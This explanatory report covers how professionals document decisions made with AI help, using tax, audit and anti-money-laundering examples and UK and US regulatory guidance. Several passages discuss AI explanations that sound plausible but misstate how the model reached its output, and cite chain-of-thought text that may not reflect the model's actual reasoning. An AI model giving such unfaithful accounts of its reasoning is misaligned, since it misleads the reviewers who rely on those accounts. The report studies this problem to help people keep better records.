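# Documenting the reasons for AI-assisted decisions

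## What it means to explain how a conclusion was reached

Tax advisers, auditors, doctors, lenders and judges now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help reach conclusions that they sign in their own names. An AI-assisted decision is a conclusion that a person or firm is responsible for and that an AI system's output contributed to. Months or years later, a regulator, a court or a senior colleague may want to know how they reached it. Documenting the decision means keeping material from the time it was made that lets someone answer. Professionals had to write down their reasons long before AI, but AI adds a difficulty because even a system's builders cannot read its workings as a series of reasons.

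Suppose a company has paid £60,000 to end a supply contract early, and its tax adviser must say whether the company can deduct the payment from its taxable profits. She types the facts into a language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned from large amounts of writing. It generates an answer that the payment is deductible, along with a paragraph of reasoning, one statutory provision and two court cases. The adviser reads the provision and the first case, and finds that the facts of the case resemble her client's. She doesn't open the second case before signing a letter that advises the company to claim the deduction. Two years later, a tax inspector asks the firm how it reached that view.

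### Cause, reliance and support

The inspector's question can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence. The inspector can be asking about cause, meaning what made the model produce "deductible" and not something else. Perhaps the training text contained many similar payments, or perhaps the adviser described the payment as "a routine business cost" and that phrase alone was enough to change the output. The inspector can also be asking about reliance, meaning what the adviser took from the output, what she checked and what she accepted unchecked. Or the inspector can be asking about support, meaning whether the law and the facts justify the conclusion, regardless of who or what first suggested it.

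What caused a conclusion, whether it is justified, and how carefully it was checked are separate questions. A stray phrase in the prompt may have caused a correct output. A tax adviser may have relied on a case that does not exist, even though the statute alone justified the deduction. She may also have checked everything carefully and still misread the provision.

A file can show what an adviser relied on and whether it supports her conclusion, even if the cause of the model's output is unknown. If the adviser noted which passages she read, why they fit the payment and that she gave the second case no weight, the inspector can open the same documents and agree or disagree with her without knowing what happened inside the model. The same would apply to a colleague's tip, because its origin matters little once she has verified it against the law.

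This is enough when the person can reach the conclusion independently of the model and has done so. Often that is impossible. A lender who acts on a model's estimate of default risk cannot look the number up in a statute, so the output is itself the evidence, and the lender needs to know which factors produced it, or at least how reliable such estimates have been. Where the law requires a firm to give reasons for a decision that a model in effect made, the true reasons are the factors that determined the model's output. An allegation of discrimination may depend entirely on whether a forbidden characteristic, or a proxy for it, influenced the output. The tax firm also needs to know the cause of a wrong answer if it wants to find out how many other files have the same fault.

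### Log, rationale and decision record

A log is an automatic record of events such as prompts, outputs, model versions and approvals. In the example, it would record the prompt the adviser submitted at 10:42, the model version and the text it returned, and her approval of the letter at 11:15. A reader could tell that thirty-three minutes passed between the prompt and the approval, but not whether she spent that time on the case.

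The rationale is the stated reasons and evidence for the conclusion. Here, it consists of the condition in the provision, the facts that satisfy that condition and the case that supports this reading. Even a detailed log does not provide reasons by itself. If there is a rationale but no log, the reader must rely on the adviser's account of what the model produced and what she saw before she signed.

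A decision record is the rationale and the logs and evidence needed to check it. For the tax advice, it would hold the adviser's reasoning, the prompt and full output, the model version, the provision as it stood on that day, the first case, and a note that the adviser did not read the second. A supervisor would most want to see that note, even though it reflects badly on the adviser.

### MYCIN and the opaque model

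The cause of a conclusion was easy to identify in an earlier kind of AI. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, stored its medical knowledge as if–then rules drawn from experts. Under Rule 009, for instance, if an organism was gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test) and round, MYCIN concluded with a certainty of 0.8 that it was *Neisseria*.

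*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays the rule it is using, Rule 037, in English. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and "facultative" (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see how MYCIN established something earlier. For the organism's response to oxygen, it cites Rule 027. For the staining result, it prints "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

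Two parts of the design made these replies possible. The builders composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so the program could print any rule as a sentence. MYCIN also built what Scott and colleagues call a history tree, which recorded each goal, the rules tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. This log worked as an explanation because its entries pointed to rules that a doctor could read. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the facility began as a debugging aid. A command showed programmers the current rule in code, and the team saw that the same rule in English would give a physician a "partial justification" for the question on the screen.

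A neural network, the kind of model behind today's language models and many scoring systems, has no such rule to display. It converts its input into numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic, using weights, often billions of them, that a training procedure gradually adjusted to improve the outputs. An engineer could log every multiplication and still not find a stated reason why an expense is deductible. The model is opaque, meaning that nobody, including its builders, can read its computation as a series of reasons. Researchers can work out part of what causes an output by altering a network's internal parts and watching the effect, but a tax adviser has no such account to put on file.

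Even MYCIN's displays did not show whether its conclusions were well supported. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), Clancey describes what he learned when he tried to teach medical students from the program's rules. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The program could show the rule, but the system did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried rules in the order people had entered them, and that order often determined which question it asked first.

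Clancey noticed a similar gap in people. Physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or justified them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. He did not regard this as a failing, since the intermediate steps stay the same from patient to patient and an expert has no need to repeat them. Because experts cannot give a full causal history of their conclusions, it is unfair to demand one from a machine in every case, and professional accountability has never depended on one. It is still fair to demand support for a conclusion, because an expert can look up the justification for a rule and write it down even if she never thought of it while applying the rule.

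### Plausible and faithful explanations

Someone who wants to know what caused an opaque model's output will usually get a post hoc explanation, which is produced afterward by a method separate from the original computation. It may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output; SHAP is the best-known example. It may also be prose, as when the adviser types "why did you conclude that?" and the model generates another paragraph.

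*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. A plausible explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. The generator learns what a good explanation looks like, but nothing in that training ties its text to the computation it is supposed to describe.

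People cannot tell by reading an explanation whether it faithfully describes how the model reached its conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, doubt the others and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its conclusions.

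A real test has to change the model or its input. In an erasure test, researchers delete the words that the explanation marks as decisive and see whether the output changes. The tax adviser could try a crude version by removing "a routine business cost" from her prompt and running the edited prompt several times. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. The paper refers to earlier work on explanation methods that give the same result even after researchers scramble the model's weights, and so explain nothing about the model.

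These tests give only partial answers because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary by task and model, and it treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that an explanation simplifies the model and so will misdescribe it on some inputs. They proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

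*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training language models on human ratings of answers may make them less likely to explain their own reasoning faithfully, which is a further reason for caution. This is a hypothesis about the cause of the problem, and experiments on chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, give more direct evidence of its extent.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation. The tax file carries a smaller risk of the same kind. The model's paragraph belongs in the log, where it is useful as a list of claims to check. If the adviser pastes it into her letter unchecked, the firm will have a fluent rationale that may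 describe neither the model's computation nor any work she did.

### Why the record must exist before anyone asks

The partner who supervises the adviser did not watch her work. He sees a signed letter, which looks the same whether she read the case or skipped it. The difference matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. He can tell which she did only if she recorded what she checked. The inspector is in the same position two years later. A decision is defensible when the firm can justify it from the record to a regulator, court or reviewer who was not present.

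The adviser's memory is a poor substitute for a record she wrote when she made the decision. People reconstruct past events when they recall them, and she would be doing so during an enquiry, when she has every motive to remember a thorough check. The example of Clancey's physicians also suggests that an expert who has to justify a conclusion afterwards may be composing the reasons on the spot. A note written at the time can still be false, or as uninformative as "AI output reviewed", so the logs and documents have to accompany it.

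The firm also cannot rely on asking the model again, because the supplier may have replaced it. Even an unchanged version can give different answers to the same prompt, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A new run is evidence about the model on the day of that run. If the firm did not keep the original prompt, output and version number, it cannot show what the adviser saw, and it has lost most of the means of investigating what caused the output.

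### The UK regulator's types of explanation

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has published one official scheme for sorting explanations. It wrote the guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and issued it in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*). The guidance covers decisions about individuals that involve their personal data. Advice on a company's supply contract would largely fall outside it, but its categories of explanation can be applied there too. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six categories.

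| Type | What it covers | Counterpart in the tax file |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons that led to the decision, in accessible terms | The provision, the first case and why they fit the payment |
| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and uses the system; whom to contact for human review | The adviser, the partner, the model's supplier |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and how | The facts in the prompt and the contract they came from |
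| Fairness | Steps against bias; whether the individual received equitable treatment | Little here; a great deal in lending |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | The firm's trials of the model on tax questions with known answers |
| Impact | Steps to consider and monitor effects on the individual and society | What the client loses if the advice is wrong |

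Each type has a process-based side, about how the organisation governs the system, and an outcome-based side, about a particular decision. The ICO adds that where a person is meaningfully involved, the organisation must also make clear how and why that person reached a judgement with the AI's help. The scheme has no separate heading for this question of reliance, so a firm could write something under all six headings without mentioning what the adviser read. The ICO's "rationale" also covers how the model's components turned inputs into outputs, so it mixes cause with support, unlike "rationale" as defined above.

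The guidance is mainly for the people a decision affects, but it also names auditors and external reviewers as an audience. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* warns that an organisation under audit will have to produce all the documentation and testing behind its explanations. An organisation that buys its system from a supplier still has primary responsibility for ensuring that the system can produce an appropriate explanation. If an off-the-shelf product has no explanatory features, the buyer may need a second model alongside it. The second model's explanation is post hoc, so someone has to assess how faithful it is to the original system.

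The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. In July 2026 the page on organisational roles carried a notice that the guidance was "under review and may be subject to change" following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That month, the list of work in progress on the ICO's *Technology* page included new guidance on automated decision-making, due in "Winter 2026", but had no separate entry for the explanation guidance. A law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, had given summer as the expected date for the new guidance. According to the same commentary, regulations have required the ICO since 12 May 2026 to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and lawyers do not expect it to take effect until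 2027.

On 30 September 2026, a board-led Information Commission took over the Information Commissioner's functions, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It keeps the abbreviation ICO. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the Commission then opened a call for evidence, from 8 October to 20 November 2026, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human oversight. The responses will inform the code. Until the code is published, a firm can use the six types as a checklist, provided it checks their current status before citing them.

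## What an auditor must put on file after using an AI tool

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present a fair picture of the business. A partner reviews the work behind the opinion before signing it, the next year's team starts from that work, and a regulator's inspectors may open the file long after the original team has moved on. Auditing standards have therefore long included a test of what the file must contain, and the test is the same when an AI tool did part of the work.

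### The experienced-auditor test

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, sets out the UK version of the test in *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025). An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what procedures the team carried out, when and how extensively; what results and evidence those procedures produced; and what significant matters came up, including the conclusions and the main professional judgements behind them.

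The standard defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical audit experience who reasonably understands audit processes, the relevant rules, the company's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry. The definition does not include knowledge of machine learning, so a file that describes a tool only in a data scientist's terms would probably fail the test.

In the United States, *AS 1215* contains nearly the same test. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of companies that sell shares to the public. Both standards require the file to name the people who did and reviewed the work, with dates, and *AS 1215* adds that the file must clearly show that the work was done. An appendix to *AS 1215*'s predecessor, *Auditing Standard No. 3*, traces the test to a rule that the US General Accounting Office had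 set for government audits. It also warns that initials beside the steps of an audit plan cannot be the only record that someone carried them out.

An auditor mostly has to document what they relied on and what supports their conclusion. They have to record what caused a tool's output only if the team's procedures depended on that cause, as in the FRC's example.

Both standards also restrict changes to the file after the work is done. The FRC warns that notes made after the work are likely to be less accurate than notes made during it. An oral explanation may clarify the file but cannot support a conclusion by itself. UK auditors have 60 days from the date of their report to assemble the final file. US auditors have 14 days under the version of the American standard that takes effect on 15 December 2026. After the deadline, auditors can add material if they record a date, a name and a reason,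 but they cannot delete any during the retention period. In the US that period is normally seven years, and by the end of it the supplier may well have replaced the AI model.

Auditors must also document information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter. The UK standard requires them to record how they dealt with the conflict, and the PCAOB requires them to keep the information itself on file. If a tool's output suggests that a company has overstated its revenue and the team decides that the tool was wrong, the team can't discard the output and file only its own conclusion.

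### Central records and the audit file

The FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025) explains how a firm might meet these requirements when it uses AI, including everything from older statistical methods to generative AI. It is guidance, so inspectors still assess firms only against the standards. Its main idea is that the firm describes and tests a tool once, in a central record that serves every audit, while each audit file covers only what that team did with the tool.

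| Subject | Central record | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does, why the firm uses it and the broad type of technology | A short description, and whether the tool helped to assess risk, supplied evidence or both |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version number |
| Suitability | The criteria for using the tool, such as the kind of data or transaction | How this audit meets the criteria |
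| Inputs | The source of training and test data, and the firm's right to use them | The data or prompts entered, any change of settings, and how the team made sure the data were complete and accurate |
| Reliability | Governance, certification tests and staff training, including training on automation bias | Evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit |
| Explainability | How the firm designed the tool to be "appropriately explainable" | No separate entry |
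| Outputs | No separate entry | How the outputs informed the team's judgement or its further work |

Certification here means the firm's own process for testing a tool before general use. The central record should also show why the firm chose that model, how developers trained it, how they limited bias and what performance standard they measured it against. The firm adds a note on the UK government's five AI principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress) if the other entries do not already cover them.

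Splitting the documentation between a central record and the audit file saves work, because a large firm may run the same tool on hundreds of audits and each team would otherwise have to copy out the same description of its architecture. But an inspector who opens one audit file must also consult the central record to follow the work, and the version number links the two. The FRC lets a team leave the number out if the firm's software blocks every version except the latest approved one. The inspector would then have to work out the version from the date of use and the central history of approvals.

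Tools from outside suppliers are harder to document. A supplier may not disclose how it developed its model, and the FRC accepts that a firm may have to rely on an independent assurance report instead. Some suppliers update their tools continuously without version numbers, in which case the firm is supposed to document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable. Nobody could later match an output from such a tool to a particular version of the model, so the saved output, with its date, is the only evidence of what the tool produced.

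How much belongs on the audit file, rather than in the firm's central records, depends on how the team uses the tool. The FRC expects more central documentation for a widely used tool and more on the audit file for a bespoke one. For example, a firm can test a prompt from its own library before any auditor uses it, but it cannot test in advance a prompt that an auditor writes herself, so that prompt has to be on the file. The American standard takes a similar approach to other subjects. A firm may keep records of matters such as staff training in a central repository if the audit file refers to it, but records specific to one audit stay with that audit.

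All of this applies to tools that carry out audit procedures. The FRC treats other tools more lightly, such as chatbots that answer questions about the firm's methods and programs that draft working papers. A team may not need to mention these unless an experienced auditor would need to know about them to understand the basis for the opinion or a significant matter. This seems sensible for a chatbot that finds the right page of a manual, but less so for drafting tools. When PCAOB staff asked mostly larger firms about their use of generative AI, some said their people could use it for initial drafts of memos related to the audit, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI*. Memos often contain the auditor's reasons. If a model wrote the first draft and the file does not mention it, a reviewer will take the reasoning as the auditor's own and may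 look less hard for evidence that the auditor checked it.

### Checking every output against its source

The FRC describes one situation in which a team can reasonably record less about an AI tool. An auditor uses a language model to research a company's operating environment as part of assessing where its accounts might be wrong, then checks everything in the output against the sources the model cited. Her conclusion rests on those sources, as the tax adviser's did on the provision and the case she had read, so it hardly matters which program found them.

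An auditor can keep less about an AI tool on file only if they check everything it produced. An auditor who checks three statements out of twenty is still relying on the model for the other seventeen, and the file should contain enough about the tool to justify that reliance. The file also has to record the check itself, with the sources, the date and the name of the person who read them.

Checking every source the model cites will expose invented or distorted facts, but it will not reveal relevant documents that the model never cited. This gap may be tolerable for a quick search that is only one of many procedures. Where completeness matters, the auditor needs some way to examine the material that the model left out.

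### The journal-testing example

A journal is an entry in a company's accounting ledger, and a false one can conceal fraud. Auditors usually look for suspicious journals by using fixed rules to pick out entries posted at odd hours or for particular amounts. The FRC imagines a firm, XYZ LLP, that audits a listed retailer and has built a tool to find subtler patterns. The tool scores each journal by how unusual it is compared with the rest.

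The FRC does not specify which of two models the firm picks. One applies statistical techniques directly to the ledger and needs no training. The other is a neural network trained on the retailer's current and past transactions. With either, the firm decides that auditors must be able to see which features of a journal contributed most to its score. If it picks the neural network, it adds a feature attribution method such as SHAP. The firm still runs its fixed rules alongside the model, because a model that looks for unusual entries can miss an improper one that someone posts every week. The firm combines the results and sets a score above which the team must investigate.

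Before running the tool, the team checks that the ledger is complete and accurate and has the necessary fields, including the time, description and value of each journal and the person who posted it. The team records that the audit meets the criteria and that the tool uses AI. The tool then flags a group of journals because their values are uncommon for entries with the same description and posting time. The team investigates and finds that the values are correct.

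The FRC gives no figures, but suppose that 200 journals are described as "stock purchase" and were all posted late on Fridays. The tool flags six that are for about £9,000; the other 194 are for about £500. Invoices show that £9,000 is a normal price for a stock order. The small entries now look unusual, because the retailer rarely buys £500 of stock. The team examines them and finds that they are delivery charges with the wrong description. In the FRC's version, too, the transactions are genuine, but the journals that the tool had not flagged have the wrong descriptions.

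Because the team knew why the tool had flagged the six entries, it looked at the comparison group, where the problem was. With only a list of suspicious entries, it could have matched six invoices to six payments and stopped. XYZ's methodology requires auditors to consider why the tool flagged a journal when they decide how to test it, and to stay alert to signs that the tool's scores are systematically wrong for this company.

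The team then documents why it concluded that none of the journals was fraudulent and why it believes that no other journals have wrong descriptions. It needs the second explanation because it had already recorded that the ledger data were accurate and now knows that some were not. The file should also give the reason for the flag. Without it, an experienced auditor would read that six journals were unusual and genuine but would not know why the team went on to examine 194 others.

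### When an approximate explanation is enough

The FRC considers a tool explainable to the extent that people can understand its behaviour or decisions, even if they cannot follow its inner workings. For neural networks, the FRC accepts approximate or post hoc explanations of how inputs influence outputs. The firm in the journal example knows that its attribution method does not reproduce the model's internal processing.

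There is a strong case for accepting an approximate explanation when it only tells the auditor where to look. She uses invoices and bank records to decide whether a journal entry is fraudulent or genuine, not the share of the score that SHAP attributes to the entry's value. If the attribution is slightly wrong, she may start with a less useful question, but the evidence she collects is still sound. Requiring a complete account of the model's computation would rule out neural networks for this task without giving her better evidence about the payment.

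An inaccurate explanation can still do harm because the auditor uses it to decide what to test. If the model flagged a journal mainly because of who posted it, but the attribution method gave most of the weight to the amount, the auditor might confirm the amount and close the query without asking about the person. The danger is greater when the team uses explanations to judge the tool. In the journal example, the team moved from the flagged entries to the unflagged ones because it believed the model was reacting to value, description and time. If the explanation had been wrong, the team would have searched the wrong group of entries.

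XYZ requires its teams to understand why it is reasonable that the model found an item unusual. A plausible reason meets this requirement, even if it is not the model's actual reason. The auditor can check the stated reason against the data without inspecting the model. If the tool gives an unusual value as the reason, she can sort the ledger to see whether the value is unusual. She can then base her further work on what she finds, although this does not prove why the model flagged the item.

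To check that the explanations are accurate, the firm could run a version of the erasure test centrally, replacing the feature named in the explanation with a typical value to see whether the journal's score falls. The test would be repeatable because the firm in the example freezes its neural network before release, so that it stops learning. The guidance asks firms to document how they designed a tool to be explainable, and the same entry could sensibly include evidence that the explanations are accurate.

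An explanation of flagged items will not show what the model missed. The FRC's firm partly covers this with fixed rules and an instruction to stay alert for systematic faults. So the regulator's position holds for a tool that directs attention, if the team obtains separate evidence about each flagged item and has another way to catch missed ones. The position would be much harder to defend if a team used the explanation as its reason for clearing an entry.

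### Generative and agentic tools

Language models widened the problem because they can write whole paragraphs of findings, while the journal tool produced scores. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) is for the central teams that build such tools and set the methods for using them. It also covers AI agents, which work towards a goal in several steps, and groups the risks to audit quality under three headings.

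The first is deficient output. A model may invent or omit information, distort a meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. The auditor can also cause the error. If she uploads last year's memo as background and the company has changed since, the model may give weight to the wrong things. To investigate such an error later, a reviewer would need the prompt and the uploaded document as well as the answer.

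The second danger is that an auditor misuses a sound output. The FRC describes a tool that searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant passages. An auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations in them. A log of the prompt and output would not reveal this mistake. It becomes visible only if the auditor also records what she took the output to mean and which procedures she left out because of it.

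The third problem is a non-compliant methodology: the tool works and the auditor follows the firm's instructions, but those instructions do not meet auditing standards. For instance, an AI tool may examine every transaction where a traditional test would take a sample, but its evidence about each transaction may be weaker than an auditor would get from a detailed check. A firm that overrates this evidence will repeat the error on every audit that uses the tool. An individual team could hardly detect the error from its own file, so the justification for the methodology belongs in the central record.

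Agentic systems add intermediate decisions. The FRC recommends control points, where the system stops until a person has reviewed an interim result, authorised an action or chosen the next step. These decisions affect everything that follows, and the FRC notes that automation bias can impair them. A file with only the final output would leave them out. For an approval to be checkable, the log needs to show who gave it and what was on the screen at the time.

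The FRC guidance also suggests requiring a system to keep a record of its goal, its current state and its key interim outputs during a long task. This is meant to keep the components working towards the original goal, which can change slightly each time the system compresses its earlier text to save space. The same record would help a reviewer find the step at which an agent went wrong.

#### Board minutes and contracts

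Auditors read the minutes of a company's board meetings to learn about the business and spot risks. In one of the FRC's examples, a firm builds a tool that uses a language model to summarise the minutes. The tool first divides the minutes into segments and gives each a fixed identifier. The model then summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across the whole period, and combines the two sets of results. The prompts, which specialists wrote and the firm tested, instruct the model to include only what is in the minutes, cite the segment behind each statement, and keep any point whose relevance is doubtful.

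The auditor must still read all the minutes herself, because checking the summary's citations alone would not show her what the summary left out. She rereads the cited segments closely wherever the summary conflicts with what she knows of the company or affects her assessment of risk. The firm considered whether a more elaborate system might make the full reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models could be consistently good enough.

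In the audit file, the team briefly records that it used a generative AI tool to focus its review of the minutes, and how the output informed any further work and its conclusions about the minutes. Everything else stays in the central record. This short note is adequate only because the auditor has read the minutes in full.

In the FRC's second example, people check less of the tool's work, so the file has to contain more. The tool reads a company's sales contracts, looks for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly, such as refund terms or contingent payments, and gives each contract a risk score. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody checks how the tool classified each contract, but the auditor considers whether the overall result fits what she knows of the company, and the tool can refer doubtful passages to her. She has to record on file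 that the team used AI, why the tool was suitable for this audit, which contracts it selected, which risk indicators it found in each one, and what tests followed.

The indicators serve the same purpose as the reasons in the journal example. A contract selected for its refund terms needs a different test from one selected for its length, so an auditor who could not see the indicator might test the wrong thing. The indicators are also easy to verify, because the tool cites the passages it relied on.

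#### Chain of thought as an explanation

The FRC suggests building tools that explain their outputs, to reduce the risk that auditors misread them. An output might include the chain of thought that led to it, with references to the information considered. This assumes that the chain of thought reports what produced the answer, which experiments on language models give reason to doubt. The references are more useful, since an auditor can open a cited clause and see whether it supports the finding. If a firm does keep the chain of thought, it belongs with the logs, like the model's paragraph in the tax file. The firm in the board-minutes example does not need it, because the design relies on citations and on reading the source.

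### How much is too much

The FRC wants documentation to be proportionate and warns that writing too much can take time away from work that would do more for audit quality. Under the general standard, according to the FRC, it is neither necessary nor practicable to document every matter considered or judgement made, and an auditor need not keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking.

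The FRC does not quantify the burden of documentation, but the concern is reasonable. An auditor who spends an afternoon describing a neural network has less time to check invoices. A reviewer may also miss the team's reasons for accepting an unusual payment if they are in one paragraph among 300 pages of prompts.

The warning applies much less to material that software can save by itself. Storing a prompt, an output and a version number adds no work, provided that the auditor does not have to copy them into a memo and the reviewer can ignore them until a question arises. The auditor has limited time to explain her judgements, and the American standard is a sensible guide to where she should spend it. Under that standard, the amount of documentation should rise with the risk of misstatement, the judgement involved and the importance of the evidence.

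Repeated runs of a tool are the hardest case. The FRC leaves it to professional judgement whether to document the key aspects of each run or only the last. The earlier runs are often false starts, with a missing column or a badly worded prompt. But suppose a team runs the journal tool with one setting and gets 90 high-risk entries, then changes the setting and gets 12. If only the second run is on file, a reader would attribute the result to the tool, when the team's choice of setting produced it. The reader also needs the first result and the reason for the change. If the discarded run bears on a significant matter and conflicts with the final conclusion, the rule on contradictory information already requires the team to account for it.

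### What American inspections can show so far

Inspections should provide evidence of whether AI records are adequate in practice. The PCAOB's inspectors look at a firm as a whole and at a selection of its audits chosen by risk, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. At the Big Four firms, they review 50 to 60 company audits a year. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Outline 2025 Inspection Priorities* lists technology used in the audit among the staff's concerns for the 2025 inspections.

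Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reported better results from that round at the six largest firms. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) covers an October staff update that described continued improvement across a broad range of firms. An overall deficiency rate can't settle the question about AI, however, because it combines audits that relied heavily on AI tools with audits that hardly used them. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, also cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

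There is also a dispute about how hard the inspectors are looking. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) cites cuts in the PCAOB's resources and staff, and raises the suspicion that its inspectors are under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. If the suspicion is right, a fall in findings would be weak evidence that the files had improved.

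In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said that the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear guidance on documentation, quality control and validating AI models (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). George Botic, another board member and the acting chair until February 2026, later invited comments on whether the growing use of AI called for changes to auditing standards (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026).

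CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* describes staff guidance from late 2025 on judging whether electronic information is reliable, and a working group's nonbinding proposal for standard categories of audit documentation. An American auditor deciding what to record about an AI tool therefore still relies heavily on the general experienced-auditor test, though she can also use the FRC's lists.

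The PCAOB is changing what its inspectors examine first. In April 2026 its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said that inspections should use firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, and that this could mean inspecting more of them (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* describes a plan to focus less on individual files and more on firms' systems of quality control. It also reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, approved amendments to the underlying quality-control standard on 2 November. The two accounts are compatible if inspectors look at more audits in less depth.

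This would make the central record more important for AI tools, because a firm's certification tests and approvals are part of its quality control. A faulty tool can affect hundreds of audits, and inspectors may find the fault faster in the test results than in any one file. They would still have to open individual files to learn whether an auditor had read the board minutes or followed up the entries the tool did not flag.

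## A money-laundering alert reviewed with AI, and how a financial firm supervises such work

US money-laundering rules require different documentation depending on what a bank decides, whereas an auditor must meet the same documentation test whatever she concludes. A bank that reports a customer's transactions to the government must keep the report and the evidence behind it, but a bank that decides there is nothing to report need not write down why. This matters when a language model drafts the decision, because a wrong recommendation to close a case steers the bank towards the outcome that requires less documentation.

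### The restaurant alert

Banks run software that raises an alert when transactions match patterns associated with money laundering. An analyst investigates each alert and either closes it or escalates it to a more senior investigator. Suppose the software raises an alert about a restaurant that has made twelve cash deposits in 30 days, each on a different day. Every deposit is between $8,200 and $9,700, and they total $108,000. The bank also uses a language model to draft a recommendation for each alert, and for this one the model writes "close, consistent with seasonal sales".

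The explanation is plausible, since restaurants take cash and many have a busy season. It is also easy to check, because a seasonal business should have had a similar month a year earlier. The analyst looks up that month and finds cash deposits of $41,000. The restaurant has deposited more than two and a half times as much this year, so she rejects the draft and escalates the alert.

Her finding disproves the only reason offered for closing the alert, but it does not prove a crime. The restaurant may have started a catering business, or its card terminal may have broken. She can record the finding in one sentence with the two figures, and the investigator can confirm both figures from the account without knowing anything about the model.

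The bank still has a reason to find out what caused the draft. If it gave the model only the 30 days of transactions, the model had no figures to show whether the activity was seasonal, and it may have generated the same phrase for other cash businesses. Someone could check what the model was given by reading the prompt in the log.

### The $10,000 threshold and the suspicious activity report

A US bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The report is routine and implies no suspicion. Some customers try to avoid it by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits. This is called structuring, and it is illegal even if the cash comes from lawful sales.

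A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential account of transactions that a financial firm thinks may involve crime. The firm sends it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and must not tell the customer. In *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (October 2025), FinCEN and four banking regulators explain that a bank must file a SAR for structuring when the transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a reporting requirement.

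Deposits close to $10,000 are not enough by themselves, according to FinCEN. A restaurant that takes in $3,000 a day in cash and goes to the bank every three days will deposit about $9,000 each time without trying to stay under the threshold. The investigator therefore needs evidence of purpose, which she might look for by comparing the deposits with the daily takings. If the restaurant deposits $9,500 after two quiet days and $9,500 after a busy weekend, the amount does not follow the sales, and the owner may be holding cash back to avoid reaching $10,000.

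The analyst's comparison with the previous year is relevant to a slightly different question, which is where the additional cash came from. Her note should keep the two questions separate. She has checked that cash is far above last year's level, but the investigator has not yet concluded that the customer is structuring.
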